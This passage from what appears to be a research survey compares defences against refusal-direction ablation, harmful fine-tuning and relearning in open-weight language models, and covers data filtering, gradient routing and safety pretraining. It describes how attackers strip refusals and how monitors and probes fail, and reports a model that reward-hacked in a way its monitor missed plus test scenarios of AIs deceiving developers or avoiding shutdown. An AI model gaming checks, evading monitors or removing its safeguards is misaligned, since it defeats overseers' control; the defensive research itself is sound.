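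Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, ablated the refusal direction more irregularly. Their method, DeepRefusal, picks each layer with probability $p$ and then each token within a chosen layer with probability $p$, so at $p$ = 0.5 it removes the direction from about a quarter of all layer and token combinations. They also addressed shallow alignment by training the models to switch to a refusal after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer.

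Harmful answers under ablation fell from 92.5% to 0.2% in Llama-3-8B and from 78.9% to zero in Gemma-7B, but only from 90.4% to 36.9% in Llama-2 7B. The 36.9% came from ablating a direction computed on the defended Llama-2 model. When the researchers instead ablated the direction computed on the original model, the defended model gave no harmful answers. After training, the model no longer depended on its original refusal direction, but it depended partly on a new one, which an attacker can find in the same way.

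The two teams disagree about whether to recompute the direction during training. Xie and colleagues found recomputed directions unstable, and when they tried recomputing on Llama-3-8B, ablation still succeeded 75.8% of the time. Yu and colleagues recomputed the direction throughout training and got good results on the same model, so whether recomputing helps probably depends on other details of the training.

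DeepRefusal also made Llama-3-8B refuse more requests that sound suspicious but are harmless. The refusal rate on these requests rose from 20.0% with no ablation to 28.5% at $p$ = 0.5 and 49.5% at $p$ = 1. Using less ablation left the model much more vulnerable to the attack, which succeeded 73.5% of the time at $p$ = 0.3, compared with 3.3% at $p$ = 0.5 in the same series of runs.

### Longer refusals

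In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) changed the refusals a model learns from, rather than its activations during training. They wrote extended refusals, which explain in full why the model is declining, and fine-tuned Llama-2 7B chat and two small Qwen2.5 models on them. Ablation then lowered these models' refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% for the undefended models.

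A stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" takes a few tokens, and a single signal may be enough to start it. A full explanation spreads the refusal over many tokens, which gives the model more chances to return to refusing. This approach resembles Labunets's idea of varying the openings of refusals, and it has the same weakness. Brugere and colleagues note that the test used only the ordinary difference in means, so it is unclear how well the models would resist an attacker who removes several directions.

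### Aliases for the refusal signal

Truong's method, AMRA, leaves the refusal mechanism in place and disguises the signal it uses, without fine-tuning. It edits the matrices that write this signal into the residual stream so that they write a random substitute, or alias. It then adjusts the later matrices that read the stream so that they respond to the alias roughly as they did to the original signal.

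Suppose one layer writes an average of (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones, and the first number is the refusal signal. AMRA replaces each unit of that signal with an alias, say (0, 0.1). The averages become (0, 2.5) and (0, 2.1), so the difference between them changes from (4, 0) to (0, 0.4). An attacker could no longer find the signal along the old direction, but could find the alias by computing the averages again. AMRA may still help in a real model because each edited layer gets its own aliases, so a direction estimated at one layer may not work at another.

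Truong tested AMRA with a refusal score on which higher values mean more refusal. After ablation, the defended Llama-3-8B scored 7.8 and the undefended model scored 5.7. On Gemma-2-9B, AMRA raised the score after ablation from −16.0 to −1.3, still far below the 7.1 that the undefended model scored before ablation. The defence did little harm to Llama's performance, but it lowered Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics from 56.2% to 33.6%.

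It is unclear how many harmful requests these models would answer after ablation. Truong also reports rates of harmful output, but they are 2% or lower even for the undefended models, so they presumably come from tests without ablation.

### Decoy directions

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, add a false signal instead of disguising the true one. They take over a few neurons that contribute little to the model. Each neuron reads how far an activation extends along the refusal direction, a number $a$, and writes a decoy at right angles to that direction, with strength

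$$s\,\beta a^2\,\sigma(\beta a)$$

where $s$ and $\beta$ are adjustable constants and $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Because of the square, the decoy grows much faster than the refusal signal, so harmful requests get a large decoy and harmless ones a small one.

Suppose $a$ averages 4 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones, and both constants are 1. The decoy is then about 15.7 for harmful requests and 0.7 for harmless ones. The difference in means is 3 along the refusal direction and 15 along the decoy, so the cosine between the difference in means and the refusal direction is 0.2. If a later layer writes a new refusal signal without a decoy, deleting the attacker's direction leaves 1 − 0.2² = 96% of that signal.

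The defence works less well where the refusal signal and the decoy occur together. Deleting the same direction from the harmful average, (4, 15.7), leaves a refusal signal of 0.8, the same as it leaves in the harmless average, because deleting a difference in means always makes the two averages equal. In this example, the decoy protects only refusal signals that the model writes separately from it. That may be why Muhamed and colleagues found that in some models the decoys had to come before the layers that control refusal. They also prove that strong decoys keep the attacker's directions nearly at right angles to refusal, but this alone does not guarantee that the refusal signal survives.

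The researchers choose the decoys by training, with all the original weights frozen. The loss rewards the model for refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones as before, and behaving the same with and without a simulated ablation. It also rewards a refusal word as the first token, because the model could otherwise satisfy the rest of the loss by starting with "Sure" and then refusing. One training run takes about two minutes. On Llama-3-8B, standard ablation produced harmful answers to 85.1% of requests without a defence, 72.3% with random decoys and 1.8% with trained ones. The method kept the attack's success rate below 10% in six model families.

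Stronger attacks were much more effective. Muhamed and colleagues also tried an automated search over ablation settings and an attack that recomputes the direction after each deletion, for up to eight rounds. They ran the same tests on several defences that require fine-tuning, including ReFAT, Circuit Breakers and RepBend. Circuit Breakers diverts the activations that lead to harmful answers, and RepBend also reshapes activations. The table shows the share of harmful answers from Llama-3-8B under each attack, and the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model answered before any attack.

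| Defence | Standard ablation | Automated search | Repeated recomputation (worst round) | Harmless requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | not reported | 94.8% |
| Decoys | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% | 91.6% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% | 60.4% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% | 95.6% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% | 98.4% |

The 65% figure is for a version with more varied decoys, designed to withstand the removal of several directions. That version is less resistant to the removal of a single direction, because it divides a limited amount of decoy signal among more directions.

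ReFAT looks good in the first column of the table and almost useless in the second. It also made the model refuse about 40% of the harmless requests. Its 60% rate of harmful answers when the attacker repeatedly recomputed the direction is partly due to damage to the model, since the model's conversation score fell as low as 2.5 out of 10 during that attack. None of the defences in the table kept harmful answers below half against this attack.

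Muhamed and colleagues also tested simpler ways to hide the refusal signal. An attacker who recomputed the direction succeeded 68% of the time when the researchers had only rotated it, and 92% of the time when their decoy grew in proportion to the refusal signal rather than to its square. These results suggest that other linear disguises may also be weak, perhaps including AMRA, which the researchers did not test.

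*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) describes another way to fake the signal. One added component distorts the activations at the layer where an attacker is likely to measure them, and another at the next layer undoes the distortion. The defence was tested with an automated search for edits that reduce refusal, counting only those that kept the model's behaviour close to the original. Across four Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models, the lowest refusal rate the search reached averaged 71.75% with the defence and 16.25% without it. Most of the remaining weakness came from attackers who estimate one direction for the whole model, as expected, since the distortion is confined to one place.

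### Making harmful and harmless requests overlap

Brugere and colleagues designed INSEP to remove the difference in means rather than disguise it. They measure how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie along the attacker's direction by their separability:

$$S = \frac{(m_{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{harmless}})^2}{v_{\text{harmful}} + v_{\text{harmless}}}$$

Each $m$ is a group's average position along the direction, and each $v$ is the variance of the group's positions, a measure of spread. If the averages are 4 apart and both variances are 1, the separability is 16/2 = 8. If training reduces the gap to 1 without changing the variances, the separability falls to 1/2 = 0.5. Shrinking all the activations would not lower the separability, because halving every activation divides both the numerator and denominator by four.

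At each training step, INSEP draws a batch of harmful and harmless requests and picks the half of each group that is easiest to tell apart. It then adjusts a small set of added weights to bring those requests closer together. Selecting these hardest cases is meant to protect against attackers who choose their own requests. The method also recomputes the direction at every step.

On its own, this goal would be dangerous. The simplest way to make harmful and harmless requests look alike is to treat them alike, by answering everything or refusing everything. The full loss therefore has three more terms:

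$$L = \lambda_d\,\frac{S}{S_0} + \lambda_r R + \lambda_c C + \lambda_p P$$

$S_0$ is the separability before training, and the $\lambda$s weight the terms. $R$ is high when the model stops giving the refusals it used to give, $C$ when it stops giving its old answers to harmless requests, and $P$ when it fails to refuse after a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is". With these terms, the model has to keep behaving differently towards the two groups while their means move together, so its refusals must now depend on something that deleting the difference in means cannot remove.

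In experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, dropping the $R$ term raised the average harm score after standard ablation from 0.05 to 0.26. Without $C$, harm stayed very low, but many answers became incoherent and the model refused far more harmless requests. Dropping the separability term raised harm after ablation to 0.38, so the other three terms do not provide the protection by themselves.

### Seven defences on eight models

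Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six earlier defences on eight open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Three of the defences, AMRA, ReFAT and ART (a method from Kuo and colleagues), were designed against ablation. The other three, which harden models more generally, were representation rerouting (the method behind Circuit Breakers); latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model to withstand disturbances to its activations; and Booster, which defends against harmful fine-tuning. Four of the five attacks edited the weights, and the fifth started the model's answer with compliant text.

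The researchers ranked the defences by a composite score:

$$(1-\text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1-\text{over-refusal}) \times \min\!\left(1, \frac{\text{exam score}}{\text{undefended exam score}}\right)$$

Coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that address the question. The score is the smallest of the three measures, so a defence that makes the model produce gibberish scores low even if the model refuses few harmless requests.

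| Defence | Mean harm | Mean composite | Composite against the worst attack | Models on which it scored below no defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0 of 8 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 | 3 of 8 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 | 2 of 8 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 | 2 of 8 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 | 3 of 8 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 | – |
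| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 | 5 of 8 |
| AMRA | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 | 4 of 7 |

The last column counts models by the mean composite. INSEP was the only defence that never did worse than leaving the model alone.

AMRA has the second-lowest harm but the lowest composite, because many of its low harm scores came from broken models. On Gemma-2-2B its harm was 0.007, but only 17% of the answers addressed the question. LAT had the lowest harm on Llama-3.2-1B, at 0.003, but the model refused about 87% of harmless requests and its exam score fell from 0.467 to 0.309. Its composite was 0.997 × 0.132 × 0.66 = 0.087, compared with 0.376 for the undefended model.

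A less obvious problem with ART was that, in one sample, Llama-3.2-1B evaded 163 of 500 harmful requests, for example by saying that it did not understand the question. The researchers checked whether the model would still help if they asked it to continue or repeated the request. None of the follow-ups produced harmful content, and 159 of them got exactly the same evasion. This looks like the result of damage to the model rather than a refusal based on what was asked.

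INSEP's developers designed the benchmark on which it does well, and some of their choices favour it. For example, INSEP trains against compliant openings, while most of its rivals do not. Leaving that attack out changed little, as INSEP still scored 0.789 and ART, the next best, scored 0.540. The developers also retrained every rival with its published default settings, which is a bigger problem. When they tried 100 configurations of several defences on Qwen2.5-7B, the best composite scores rose from 0.459 to 0.763 for representation rerouting, from 0.416 to 0.743 for AMRA and from 0.607 to 0.730 for ART. The best INSEP configuration reached 0.949. INSEP therefore kept its lead on that model, but the main table understates how well the alternatives can perform.

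This matters most for AMRA, because Truong chose its settings separately for each model, though the poor result on the small Gemma model agrees with the damage Truong saw in a larger one. For ReFAT, Muhamed and colleagues tested previously released Llama-3-8B weights and found that standard ablation rarely worked. Brugere and colleagues found that their own ReFAT models were, on average, more harmful after standard ablation than undefended ones (0.643 against 0.455). The results do not strictly conflict, because Brugere and colleagues used different models and let the attacker choose the layer, but a poor reconstruction of ReFAT could also explain part of the gap.

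INSEP was weakest on Mistral-7B, where its mean composite score was 0.629 and ART's was 0.614. Against the worst attack on that model, representation rerouting scored slightly higher than INSEP (0.581 against 0.559), even though over a third of the rerouted model's answers were incoherent.

### Attacks that INSEP has not faced

INSEP normally protects only the last token of the input, so an attacker can look for the refusal direction at other positions. When an attacker could search the last five input tokens in Llama-3.2-1B, the worst-case harm score was 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model. Training on all five positions reduced the score to 0.13 but took more than three times as many steps. The attacker gained less from estimating the direction on a separate collection of requests, which produced a harm score of only 0.033.

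Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model. INSEP suppresses only the difference in means, so gradient descent, which Wollschläger and colleagues used to find refusal directions, might find one that INSEP leaves in place. Nobody has published a test of INSEP against the repeated recomputation that beat every defence in the decoy study. The decoy method appeared too late to be included in the INSEP benchmark, so nobody has yet run the two most promising defences against the same attacks.

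Harmful fine-tuning is a more basic gap. The DeepRefusal and decoy directions papers treat it as out of scope, and Brugere and colleagues left it out of their main benchmark but ran a small test on Llama-3.2-1B. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the harm score was 0.727 for the undefended model and 0.717 for INSEP, and no defence differed from the undefended model by more than 0.07. This fits the TamperBench results. These defences seem to add almost no protection against anyone who can fine-tune the model, though they may stop someone who can run an ablation program but has no harmful examples to train on.

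### What hidden signals cost defenders

Developers also use the difference between harmful and harmless activations, to monitor models with probes. A defence that hides this difference from attackers might hide it from the probes too. Brugere and colleagues tested whether INSEP does this.

A request can be scored by how far its activations extend along the difference in means. At one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, INSEP lowered the AUC of this score from 0.997 to 0.488, about chance. A probe built only by subtracting averages would therefore stop working, but the best linear classifier, refitted to the defended model, still had an AUC of 0.999.

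Both results are possible because a small gap between the groups' averages can still be informative if the spread within each group is smaller. Suppose the averages differ by 0.1 in each of two numbers, and the variance within each group is 1 for the first number and 0.0004 for the second. Along the difference in means, which mixes the two numbers equally, the separability is about 0.02. Along the second number alone, it is 0.01/0.0008 = 12.5. A classifier that accounts for the spread will use the second number, which simply subtracting the averages would miss.

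An attacker could try deleting the direction that a probe still uses to find the difference, but when the researchers did this, the harm score was only 0.036. Even in the undefended model, deleting the probe's direction gave a lower harm score than deleting the difference in means (0.40 against 0.54). The probe seems to detect the content of the request rather than the decision to refuse, since the same direction already separated the groups at the model's first layer. This is another case of a model containing information that its refusals don't depend on.

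So monitoring can still work with INSEP if the developer refits the probe. The evidence comes only from one small model and requests from INSEP's own training collection. A probe that detects content may also fail on unfamiliar wording, as Wang and colleagues found for other probes.

None of the studies measured how the other defences affect probes, so the effects described here are inferred. AMRA moves the refusal signal, so a probe fitted beforehand would probably need refitting. Decoys might make harmful requests easier to detect, because they add a large signal that depends on the request's harmfulness. But the probe would then be detecting the decoy, and could fail on any request that triggered a refusal without triggering the decoy.

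These defences may hinder outside auditors more than the developer, who knows what changed in the model. Suppose an auditor ablates a released model's difference-in-means direction and finds that the model still refuses. Refusal may no longer depend on any single direction, or the auditor may have deleted a decoy. Developers who use these defences would need to disclose them, or a routine check could make a model look much safer than it is.

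## Removing dangerous knowledge instead of guarding it

Methods that hide or reinforce a refusal direction leave the model's dangerous knowledge in place. A developer can instead try to ensure that the model lacks this knowledge. An adversary who removed the model's refusals would then still have to teach it that knowledge.

### Unlearning and relearning

Unlearning means training a finished model to lose chosen knowledge. One widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's activations for the unwanted subject towards a random vector while keeping its other activations close to their original values. Circuit breaking similarly trains a small set of added weights to rotate the activations for harmful text to right angles with their original direction and leave the activations for harmless text unchanged.

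Both methods change how a model processes a subject, but the knowledge may survive underneath, as old abilities did under the wrappers that Jain and colleagues described. To test this, researchers use relearning: they fine-tune the model on text about the subject and count how many tokens it needs to match a model that never lost the knowledge. A few pages cannot contain a whole subject, so a model that recovers after reading that little must have kept most of the knowledge. Unlearned models usually recover quickly. Qi and colleagues found that models trained with TAR can recover even when the text doesn't cover the subject.

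### Leaving a subject out of the training data

Data filtering removes documents about a subject before pretraining so that the model does not learn it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their filter targeted an area of biology that is a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to weapons, and it flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A looser version, used only in the last stage of training, had a small classifier check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

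It is hard to measure what a model does not know, because a model can answer some test questions correctly without knowing the subject. On the public multiple-choice test that the researchers started from, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

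The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards. The fine-tuning may still have had some effect during those steps, since *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes the same 10,000 steps as the amount of training it can take to recover the lost performance.

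Filtering and circuit breaking differed more clearly when the fine-tuning data was harmless. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the removed biology, but it quickly made circuit breaking stop working. Since the filtered models gained none of this knowledge from the same text, the models with circuit breaking must have had it before fine-tuning.

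Before tampering, the two safeguards looked about equally good, so a developer who ran only ordinary tests would have had little reason to prefer either. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when the model could not compare the choices.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with deliberately false biology to the training data. This slowed relearning slightly at best and often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect the false documents still familiarised the models with biological concepts, which helped the models guess.

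### Knowledge from outside the model

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked models each question with and without its summary. With the summary, the filtered models answered well. Models with circuit breaking still answered badly, because circuit breaking interferes with how a model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from. Combining filtering with circuit breaking therefore covered more kinds of attack than either did alone. But no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a summary in the prompt.

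The importance of this weakness is debatable. Someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may add little. The same property could even be useful on a hosted model, because the provider could let only trusted users connect a filtered model to a database on the restricted subject.

An adversary who already has good training data is a bigger problem. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that, with suitable text at hand, reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing. They also filtered the training data of protein-sequence models. Fine-tuning on the removed data restored nearly all the lost performance, at modest cost even in the largest model.

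O'Brien and colleagues think such data could be hard to obtain. The test questions and text they used cost their creators over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. However, an adversary's costs may be very different from those of making a careful research dataset.

Filtering can remove any subject, including ones that people have good reasons to learn about. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could be used for censorship, points out that a model cannot produce information missing from its pretraining data unless someone trains it further or supplies the information. A government could use filtering to keep information about a political event out of a model.

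### Confining knowledge to marked weights

A filter has to classify hundreds of millions of documents and will get some wrong. Gradient routing (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) keeps the unwanted documents in the training data but controls which weights can learn from them. The developer deletes those weights before releasing the model.

Defenders can also use localisation and ablation to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Removing it cleanly requires the same conditions as ablating refusal, but the developer can create those conditions during training. Cloud and colleagues note that it is very difficult to find the exact part of a trained model responsible for a task, which may be why models quickly relearn a concept after researchers prune them to remove it. With gradient routing, the developer chooses in advance which part of the model will learn the knowledge.

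Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It adds one factor to the ordinary training step:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,m_w(x)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial w}$$

Here $m_w(x)$ is 1 if the example $x$ is allowed to change the weight $w$, and 0 otherwise. The original method blocked the training signal at certain activations as it passed back through the model, which also distorted the signal for earlier layers and let some of the unwanted knowledge reach ordinary weights. SGTM computes every slope as usual, then discards those for weights the example is not allowed to change.

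The developer marks a few attention heads and MLP units in each layer and sorts the training data into three groups.

| Training data | While the model processes it | Weights that it updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All weights are active | Only the marked ones |
| Labelled as other subjects | The marked weights are set to zero | Only the unmarked ones |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | All weights are active | All of them |

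The restriction on unwanted text keeps the subject out of the ordinary weights. Training on the other labelled text with the marked weights switched off teaches the model to work without them, so deleting them later does little damage. Some text is left unlabelled because no classifier is certain about everything, and this group usually contains most of the data.

### How unlabelled examples end up in the right place

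Unlabelled text about the unwanted subject can update every weight, but it may teach the ordinary weights less about that subject than expected. A small invented example shows why. Suppose a model's score for some fact is the sum of an ordinary weight and a marked weight, both starting at 0, and training aims for a score of 4. At each step, every weight that may change moves by half the remaining gap.

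The first labelled example moves the marked weight to 2, and the second moves it to 3. The gap is then 1, so the unlabelled example that follows moves both weights by 0.5, the marked one to 3.5 and the other to 0.5. Deleting the marked weight leaves a score of 0.5. If a filter had discarded the two labelled examples, the gap would still have been 4 at the unlabelled example. Both weights would have moved by 2, and the model would have learned the whole fact.

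Cloud and colleagues call the general effect absorption. In one experiment, they trained a 303-million-parameter model so that, in certain layers, the word "California" could affect learning only through one entry of the residual stream. Afterwards, the words most closely associated with that entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not routed any of these.

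Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in small models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The largest model's ordinary weights learned as much Spanish from it as a normal model would learn from 965,000 tokens, about 0.7% as many. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Unlabelled Spanish text also changed the marked weights more than the ordinary ones, relative to their size, so absorption in a real model involves more than the shrinking gap in the invented example.

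### Relearning biology

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They marked one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each layer. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also lacked the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They also applied RMU.

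They then fine-tuned each model on a mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all the data.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
| --- | --- |
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

The original training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The SGTM model needed two-thirds of that amount to catch up, so it nearly had to learn the subject again. The RMU model needed only a tenth, which suggests that RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge.

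SGTM was no harder to reverse than strict filtering, and the gap between 85 and 92 million tokens is only 25 training steps. However, the SGTM model ended up knowing less biology than either filtered model, while predicting text on medicine, chemistry and the environment better than the strictly filtered model. It learned general knowledge more slowly, as if about 5% of the training computation had been wasted.

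How well such removal works probably depends on how closely the unwanted subject is tied to others. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) used SGTM for different shares of training to produce models in which biology was entangled with other knowledge to different degrees. Unlearning did more collateral damage in the models where biology was more entangled.

### Larger models

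The models in the SGTM study are tiny by current standards. Several teams extended the work in 2026, and most of their results suggest that removal during pretraining works better in larger models, at least up to a few billion parameters.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They hid individual medical words and passages instead of discarding whole documents. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30, presumably because many documents mainly about something else contain some medicine.

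In relearning tests on their largest models, models trained with this token filtering needed 13 times as many tokens as models unlearned with RMU, but models trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. The latter gap is much smaller than the sevenfold gap in the Wikipedia experiment, so the benefit of filtering over unlearning depends a good deal on how thorough the filter is.

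Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, scaled gradient routing from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, adds a separate small module for each restricted subject. In their main experiments, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer can train once, keep all the modules for trusted users, and delete some or all of them for everyone else. Data filtering would need a separate training run for each combination of subjects.

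GRAM closely matched filtering at every model size, and did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the data. In that case, the GRAM model with its modules deleted predicted text on the restricted subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training, while the filtered model did as well as one that had completed 85%. Even perfect removal would not bring these figures to zero, because a model that knows nothing about virology can still predict much of an article about it from general knowledge of English.

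Their evidence on tampering is more limited. They fine-tuned on only about 500,000 tokens per subject and expect that an adversary with much more data could recover part of the knowledge. They trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above. They also did not study how chat training, which nearly every released assistant goes through, would affect the separation.

The most recent of these studies, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), combines filtering with active suppression. Glarou and Jaggi removed medical documents from the training data and, at regular intervals during pretraining, adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of them. A model with about 1 billion parameters trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered one, 20 times as many as after filtering alone. Adding RMU to a filtered model raised the requirement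 by only about half.

The 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. They are also far fewer than the 92 million tokens in the Wikipedia study, but the two numbers are not comparable because Glarou and Jaggi used different training data and a different target. They also fine-tuned and tested on text from the same source, so some of the rapid gain may have come from learning its style. Every method they tested eventually failed, and on medical exam questions, the suppressed model's advantage over one with token filtering had disappeared by the end of the fine-tuning.

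### Why absence does not work for refusals or honesty

Filtering and routing can make a model ignorant of dangerous subjects, but they cannot by themselves make it refuse requests or tell the truth. Refusal and honesty are behaviours, so a developer cannot produce them by leaving something out. Removing every example of lying from the training data would not make a model honest, because false sentences use the same vocabulary and grammar as true ones. The model might also be worse at recognising lies.

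O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge from propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, whereas a model can pick up a propensity from almost anywhere in the data because no precise facts are needed. They propose this distinction to explain why their results appear to conflict with those of two other teams. Those teams filtered out toxic or otherwise harmful text and found that their models were sometimes easier to attack with prompts, even after safety training. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned one of those teams' models, the filtered versions were not consistently more resistant than the unfiltered ones.

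An adversary also has to teach a model much more to restore removed knowledge than to undo a refusal. A model that still has the knowledge only needs to learn to answer the questions it refuses, and Qi and colleagues showed that ten examples can be enough. Restoring a technical subject means teaching thousands of separate facts, and learning one often helps little with the next.

For dispositions, adding good examples can work better than removing bad ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) gave models with 6.9 billion parameters scenarios in which an AI could misbehave, such as by deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad option 45% of the time. Filtering out discussion of AI lowered this to 31%, while adding synthetic documents about AIs behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training text, lowered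 it to 9%. The rates were 40%, 22% and 6% on scenarios the researchers had written no documents for, so the models had not simply memorised the right answers.

Gradient routing can also remove some unwanted behaviour, so the distinction is not absolute. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied it to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles where it could cheat in three ways, with a monitor that recognised only one. Flagged attempts could update only a set of added weights, which the researchers deleted afterwards.

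Before the deletion, the model cheated in the detectable way on up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, it almost never cheated in any way, and it solved more puzzles than it had before training. When the researchers instead penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, the model switched to a kind that the monitor missed and cheated that way on about 26% of attempts. A version of the method for ordinary fine-tuning also worked on a model with 32 billion parameters.

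Reward hacking was a good candidate for deletion because the model learned most of it during training that the researchers controlled, and no useful ability depended on it. A general willingness to answer questions is different because a helpful model needs it. The method is also suited only to behavior the developer wants to remove, since confining refusal to a marked set of weights would make it easier for an adversary to delete.

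A developer can still train a filtered model to refuse questions on the removed subject, which is useful because the model may otherwise answer them with confident nonsense. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token filtering, which hid medical words during training, refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusing other questions. The model trained with document filtering refused both kinds at similar rates. They suggest that token filtering makes refusal easy to learn because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The control is coarse, however, since the filtered models were worse than an unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease.

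Such a model's refusals are probably no harder to ablate than any other model's, but the adversary would gain much less by ablating them. When asked about bone cysts, one of Rathi and Radford's filtered models described them as a type of bacteria.

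## Building safe behaviour or readable structure in from the start

Developers usually train a model to behave safely only after pretraining, which may be why a small change can remove that behaviour. Some researchers have tried to build it in earlier, by changing the text the model learns from or how it responds to later fine-tuning. Others design models whose internal parts people can read. These methods shape the model more deeply than a safeguard added at the end, but an adversary who downloads the weights can still edit every part.

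### Safety pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and altered the web text according to how harmful it was. Classifiers scored each text from 0 (safest) to 5. Texts that scored 0 stayed as they were. Another language model rewrote texts that scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts but explaining the harm. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

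The researchers rewrote texts that scored 4 or 5 as refusal dialogues, in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why. They also turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson, so that the model would also be trained on the same principles outside conversations.

The last ingredient was a harm tag, a special token scattered through harmful passages at about 5% of positions. A model trained on tagged text learns to predict the tag where the content is harmful. While the model writes an answer, a search procedure can compare several continuations and drop the half that make the tag most likely to come next. If four continuations give the tag probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.60, the search drops the last two.

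After pretraining, the models received chat training that included refusals. They all then refused nearly every harmful request, so an ordinary safety test at that point could not have told them apart. Large differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which is harmless but can weaken refusals.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after fine-tuning on mathematics |
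| --- | --- |
| Unaltered text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with harm tags | about 8% |

Training only on safe text made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. The result also fits the earlier distinction between knowledge and behaviour. The researchers credit the moral lessons with the largest gain, but by their figures the refusal dialogues lowered the rate more, by 8.5 points compared with 5.1 for the lessons.

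The tag results are the most direct evidence that the stage of training matters. When the tags were added only during chat training, the fine-tuned model answered about 30% of harmful requests, compared with 8% when the tags were in the pretraining data. The 8% figure probably depends on the search that avoids the tag, and anyone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave that search out.

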